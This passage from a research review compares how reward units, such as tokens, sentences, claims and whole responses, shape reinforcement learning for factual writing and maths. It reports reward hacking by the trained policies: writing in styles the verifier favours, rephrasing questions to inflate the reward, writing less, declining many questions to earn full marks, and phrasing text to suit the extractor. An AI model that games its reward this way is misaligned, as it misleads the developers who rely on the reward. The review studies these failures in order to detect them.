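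With a 1.1-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, segments with two uncertain tokens worked slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 worked much worse. Very fine cuts would probably gain little, because the true change in value usually shrinks as segments get shorter, while estimating each value from nine attempts leaves a standard error of up to 0.17 at any segment length. Cutting at uncertain tokens also worked better than cutting at line breaks or into three segments of equal length.

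Guo and colleagues' improvement came partly from segments and partly from updating only the tokens that the model was unsure about. Their full method reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Applying the same restriction to GRPO, without segments, raised its score to 53.6%, closing almost three quarters of the gap.

In a test of longer reasoning, 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained on competition problems. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens per problem, the model trained with segment credit scored 73.6% on MATH500, and the one trained with GRPO scored 62.0%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%. Segment credit seems mainly to have taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens.

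### How much the size of the unit matters

| Source | Units compared | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence, whole text | Toxicity classifier and total reward, but not the penalty weight | Sentences better |
| Yin and colleagues | Token, clause or sentence, learned segment, whole response | Starting model and data, with a new reward model per unit | Learned segments best by 3 to 5 points, length-controlled |
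| Yin and colleagues | Entropy cut-offs from 1.5 to 2.25 | Everything except the cut-off | 1.75 to 2.25 clearly better than 1.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Token, sentence, whole response | Starting model and data, with a new reward model per unit | Sentences well ahead of tokens, almost level with whole responses, length-controlled |
| Qiu and colleagues | Sentences from SaT splitters with 1, 3 and 9 layers | Training method | 1 layer worst, 3 and 9 layers within 0.06 points |
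| Chai and colleagues | 1, 3, 5 or 10 tokens, whole response | Whole-response reward | Single tokens worst, best size depends on task and judge |
| Guo and colleagues | 2, 5 or 100 uncertain tokens | Right-or-wrong reward | 2 slightly better than 5, 100 much worse |

Performance varies little across medium-sized units. Yin and colleagues' better-performing cut-offs produced segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens, so the average length could double without much harm. Their results dropped sharply when segments became too short, possibly because a learned reward model has trouble judging fragments. Guo and colleagues had an exact check of the final answer, and their results dropped sharply only when segments became too long to locate a mistake.

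Only Yin et al. and Qiu et al. adjust their win rates for length, and in both cases the adjustment changes the results for sentence-level rewards. Chai et al. do not adjust their reward scores or win rates, so output length could explain part of the differences between block sizes.

None of these experiments shows whether a policy learned to adapt its writing to its segmenter. Yin and colleagues plot the average segment length in the trained models' answers at each cut-off, but a higher cut-off produces longer segments in any text, so the plot doesn't show whether the models' writing also changed.

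## Which reward designs depend least on the unit, and how can that be tested?

A yes-or-no verdict on the whole response depends least on the unit because the response is not divided, but it gives no partial credit. Checking a single doubtful claim or rewarding changes in the chance of success keeps more detail, though both still depend somewhat on how the response is divided. Training the extractor is a different approach that tries to find a good way to divide the response instead of avoiding division.

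### One verdict for the whole response

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* scores the whole response at once, without extracting claims. For each prompt, the developers store up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a search program picks the eight passages that best match the response, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reads them with the prompt and the response. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Because this takes a single model call, the method processes responses two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

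The paper trained two smaller Qwen models with each reward. The false-claim rate is the share of extracted claims that the evidence doesn't support, averaged over two sets of prompts that ask for long answers. The AlpacaEval win rate is length-controlled.

| Model and reward | False claims | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, no training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| 8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| 8B, whole-response verdict | 37.5% | 53.9% |
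| 4B, no training | 66.2% | 41.7% |
| 4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 38.4% |
| 4B, whole-response verdict | 37.7% | 43.0% |

The improvement is measured in atomic claims, a unit the reward never used. On biographies, the 8B model went from 30.0 to 13.6 claims per answer, but correct claims hardly fell (8.8 to 8.6).

Timing may explain part of the gap in win rates. The researchers stopped a run once any general benchmark had dropped by more than 10%. The 8B VeriScore model's win rate had fallen 23% from its starting value, so the model was already past that limit when they evaluated it.

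Removing the unit is not enough by itself. In one variant, the same verifier rated the whole response from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to write in styles that the verifier scored highly. Another variant kept VeriScore's claims but gave a reward of 1 for a score above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It also remained sensitive to style. But this isn't a fair test of claims against whole responses, because whether an answer passes a threshold of 0.5 still depends on how it is split into claims. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 20 fails, but if the extractor splits three of the supported claims in two, it passes with 12 out of 23. A fairer comparison would require every claim to be supported.

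The verdict gives no partial credit, which can leave training with nothing to learn from. If 5% of a model's answers to a prompt are free of errors, a group of eight answers contains no error-free one about 66% of the time. All eight then get 0, so GRPO treats them the same. The verdict also doesn't show where the error is.

Refusals are a further problem because "I don't know" always earns 1, the most any answer can earn. The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the model answering. In one test where the researchers set that penalty too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained 8B model declined 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

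The verifier also passes a false statement if the stored pages don't mention its subject. Checkers in the RefChecker study generally judged whole responses less accurately than sentences or triplets.

### One disputed claim at a time

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns fact-checking into a game between two language models. One writes a biography, and the other, the critic, picks the statement most likely to be false. The critic gives the sentence's number and states the claim in at most eight words. A program first checks that the sentence makes this claim, so that the critic can't win by inventing errors. FActScore's fact-checker then compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the writer gets 0. The scores are reversed if it is true.

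The unit matters less as the critic gets better at finding false claims. If the critic picked claims at random, the writer's average reward would be the share of claims that are true. This is factual precision, which depends on the extractor. A perfect critic would find a false claim whenever there was one, so the reward would be the minimum over all claims, and only an error-free biography would earn 1. As the critic improves, the reward moves from the mean towards the minimum, which depends less on the number of claims.

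Repeated claims also lose their effect on the reward, because the critic outputs only one claim however many the sentence could yield. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the singer Aaron Kwok that an extractor may turn into seven claims, six of which overlap.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote eight-sentence biographies. FactTune-FS is an earlier method that checks every extracted claim.

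| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore | Fact checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The test covered only 50 people, so the lead of 0.022 is less impressive than the reduction in checks of more than four fifths. Both methods also trained on the fact-checker that later evaluated them. The prompt fixed the number of sentences, which limited how far the writer could shorten its answers.

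The critic has to be trained throughout the run. With a 4-billion-parameter model, freezing the critic gave a slightly higher FActScore than training it (0.825 against 0.817), but the biographies contained 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6 because the writer had learned to write less. By the end, about 81% of the frozen critic's error flags were wrong, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's.

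RLAC finds at most one error per answer, so a biography with ten errors does worse than a biography with one only because the critic is more likely to find an error in it. Developers must also train the critic as a second model. And since the critic has to identify one sentence and one short claim, it has no good way to report an error that spans sentences, such as events in the wrong order.

### Paying for progress

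Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step of a maths solution for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They measure that chance with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. If $Q^\mu_h$ is the prover's success rate after step $h$, the step's progress is

$$A^\mu_h = Q^\mu_h - Q^\mu_{h-1}.$$

A prover that is too strong succeeds from almost any point, so its success rate barely changes from one point to the next. Rewarding such a prover's success rate itself, instead of the change in it, was worse because the policy learned to write only rephrasings of the question. Each rephrasing kept the success rate high and so earned a high reward, but a reward for progress, meaning the change, would have been about zero. In training runs with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding a progress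 reward to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples.

These differences telescope, so extra line breaks don't change their total. But Setlur and colleagues update the model using each step's own progress, plus the policy's chance of success after that step, rather than the total. Suppose one step raises the prover's success rate by 0.3 and the next lowers it by 0.2. The tokens in the second step get −0.2 for progress if the steps are separate and +0.1 if a missing line break merges them.

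A developer could remove this dependence by crediting each step with all the progress from that step onwards. The credit is then the final success rate minus the rate just before the step. The rate before the step is already fixed when the model writes the step, so subtracting it makes training less noisy but doesn't change what the model learns on average. Apart from this baseline, every step gets the same score, which is the score of the finished response. The shaping rewards in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) add up to the score of the final response, so the method never has to score the sentences in between. There is therefore a trade-off between step-level information and full independence from where the response is cut. The model learns something extra from the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues because each step keeps its own credit, and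 that credit depends on where the step ends.

The Delta rule of Gao and colleagues depends only partly on the unit, because moving the end of a step changes its credit but dividing the later text differently does not.

Some progress rewards don't telescope. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced MRT, which measures progress over longer stretches of reasoning, separated by words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". At the end of each stretch, MRT tells the model that time is up and records how often its answer is right. It defines progress as the difference in this success rate between neighbouring stretches, which does telescope. In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead describe MRT's bonus as the final outcome minus the success rate before each segment, and say that the intermediate rates cancel.

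In the formula Ai and colleagues print, the success rates at intermediate cuts don't cancel, so the total bonus depends on how the solution is segmented. For a correct solution whose success rate is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 before its three segments, each bonus is 1 minus the rate. The bonuses are therefore 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which sum to 1.5, and an extra cut at a point where the rate is 0.5 adds another 0.5. The differences between successive rates, counting a final rate of 1, sum to 0.8 with or without the extra cut. Ai and colleagues identify a related flaw, that a model could gain reward by falling to a low success rate and then recovering.

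SHAPE gives segment $k$ a reward of $\gamma_k\Phi_{k+1}-\Phi_k$, where $\Phi_k$ is the success rate before the segment. The discount $\gamma_k$ falls linearly from 1 to 0.9 as segment length increases to a reference length, then stays at 0.9. This discourages long-windedness and makes the total reward depend less on where the text is cut than a fixed discount would. For example, if the success rate stays at 0.8 throughout a segment of exactly the reference length, the whole segment loses 0.08, the same as its two halves together. With a fixed discount of 0.9, each half would lose 0.08. But a segment of twice the reference length also loses only 0.08, while its halves would lose 0.16 together, so SHAPE penalizes very long segments less than it would if they were split.

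With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SHAPE averaged 54.7% on five maths benchmarks, against 52.1% for GRPO, and its solutions were 32% shorter. Accuracy rose as the number of segments increased from one to eight, then levelled off. Replacing the method's entropy-based cuts lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by only 0.3 points. Random cuts ruined training in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but their PRM is designed to detect errors in whole steps, while SHAPE rewards changes in value.

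Correctness scores can be made nearly as consistent. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trains a model to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong if all earlier steps were right. Multiplying $1-h(t)$ across all steps gives the probability that the whole solution is right. Splitting a step leaves this product unchanged as long as the estimates are accurate.

None of these methods has access to the true chance of success. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains models to write computer-checked proofs, therefore uses the shaping formula only as a guide to what good step credit looks like and claims no guarantee from it. Estimating the chance also takes extra computation, although SHAPE keeps the increase in training computation to 17% by limiting each trial answer to 16 tokens. The trials also need a final answer to check,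 so progress rewards don't carry over directly to factual writing such as biographies, which have no final answer.

### Training the extractor

Lu and colleagues trained a splitter to make its verifier more confident, with mixed effects on accuracy. Two papers from 2026 use stricter rewards. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract claims from sentences that people have labelled true or false. The model earns reward when the verifier's verdict on its claims matches the label, when its output has the right format, and when a language model approves each claim on a checklist.

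The trained extractor reached an average macro-F1 of 71.75% over six test settings, compared with 69.76% for VeriScore's prompt with the same starting model and 65.91% for Lu and colleagues' splitter. The extractor produced 8.1 claims per text, against 8.3 for VeriScore's prompt, 22.9 for FActScore's and 1.7 for Lu and colleagues' splitter. Since the extractor and VeriScore's prompt produced nearly the same number of claims, the extractor's 2-point gain must come from which claims it writes and how it words them.

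The extractor may adapt to its verifier's weaknesses. A sentence counts as supported only if every claim passes, so if the sentence is true, leaving out a claim that the verifier tends to reject wrongly can only raise the extractor's reward. The checklist doesn't penalise the omission because it covers only the claims that are present. Labels reduce this problem for false sentences, because leaving out the false part leads to the wrong verdict. But MiniCheck was the verifier for both the training reward and the test scores, and a different verifier might work best with different claims.

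Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, split a claim into questions instead of smaller claims, and combine seven rewards. One controls the number of questions. If a reference list has $n^*$ questions, writing $n$ earns

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\left|\frac{n}{n^*}-1\right|\right),$$

so with a reference of three, three questions earn 1, four earn 2/3 and six earn 0. This caps the count but ties the reward to whichever model wrote the reference list.

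Another reward tests whether each question is needed. A judge model reaches a verdict using all the answers, then reaches another with one answer removed. A question scores 1 if the verdict is right only with its answer, 1/2 if the verdict is right either way, and −1 if its answer turns a right verdict into a wrong one. The whole list gets the lowest of these scores, so useful questions can't offset a harmful one. Roy Dipta and colleagues adopted this test because a judge that only rated relevance gave nearly every question about 0.9. They also multiply the scores for whether a question is answerable, addresses a single point and is correctly answered, because in a sum a high score on one could make up for failure on another.

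The necessity test would remove many of the duplicates that inflate factual precision, but it is better suited to a single verdict than to a reward. For example, both halves of the claim "Lovelace was French and died in Paris" are false, so the judge can still reach the right verdict if the answer to either question is removed. The test therefore counts both questions as redundant, even though a reward that gives partial credit needs to count both errors.

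Both teams trained their extractors to check finished texts, not to reward a policy. A developer who wants to use one to train a policy should freeze it first. If the extractor kept learning, the same biography could earn different rewards at different points in training, and a rising reward might mean only that the extractor had become more lenient.

### A re-segmentation test

Published robustness tests are a starting point for testing reward designs. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites the examples in RewardBench in ways that should preserve their meaning, or at least keep the better response better. The top reward models on RewardBench were all brittle under small changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counts 28 kinds of rewrite in the benchmark and reports large drops in accuracy after even minor edits. Most such reward models score whole responses, so a reward that uses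 no segmenter can still be sensitive to form and needs the same test.

What follows is a proposal, and published work covers only parts of it. The researcher takes perhaps 200 prompts, samples eight answers to each from the model about to be trained, and scores them with the reward. The researcher then scores these versions:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The unchanged text, scored again | Noise from the extractor and scorer |
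| Neighbouring sentences joined with "and" or a semicolon | Fewer sentences |
| Compound sentences split into short ones | More sentences |
| Prose turned into a list, or a list into prose | Line breaks and introductory lines |
| The same solution with new step markers | Step boundaries alone |
| A paraphrase with the same sentence boundaries | Sensitivity to wording |

A program can move step markers without changing any words. The other rewrites need checking, because a language model that splits a sentence may drop a "because" or a "may". *reWordBench* acknowledges that its paraphrases are not strictly guaranteed to preserve meaning. Human reviewers should compare a sample of rewrites with the originals, and the researcher should discard any rewrite that adds or loses a claim.

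The average change in reward is the easiest result to report, but it can be misleading. Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, and after rewriting they score 0.72, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.45. The average has risen by less than 0.003, yet the first two answers have changed places. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the more useful figure is the share of those orderings that reverse:

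$$\frac{\text{pairs with } R_i>R_j \text{ before and } R_i<R_j \text{ after}}{\text{pairs with } R_i>R_j \text{ before}}.$$

The reversal rate here is one in six. The rate for unchanged text shows how many reversals come from noise alone. Yes-or-no rewards produce many ties, so the researcher should count separately the pairs that become tied or stop being tied.

A second measure more closely reflects what a policy could exploit. The researcher rewrites only the worse answer in each pair, scores every version, and records how often the best-scoring version outscores the better answer. If this almost never happens, changing an answer's form raises the reward little compared with improving its content.

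Tests of step rewards also need to report the share of tokens whose credit changes sign when the step markers move, as it did for the second step's tokens, from −0.2 to +0.1.

During training, the researcher would record total length and the number of sentences, claims and steps per 100 words at regular intervals. Gao and colleagues already plot step counts this way. A second extractor that isn't used in the reward should also count the claims. If claims per 100 words rise only in the training extractor's count, the policy has probably learned phrasing that this extractor splits more finely. If both counts rise, the writing may simply have become denser. A parallel run rewarded with one verdict per response would show how much of the change happens even when the reward doesn't count pieces.
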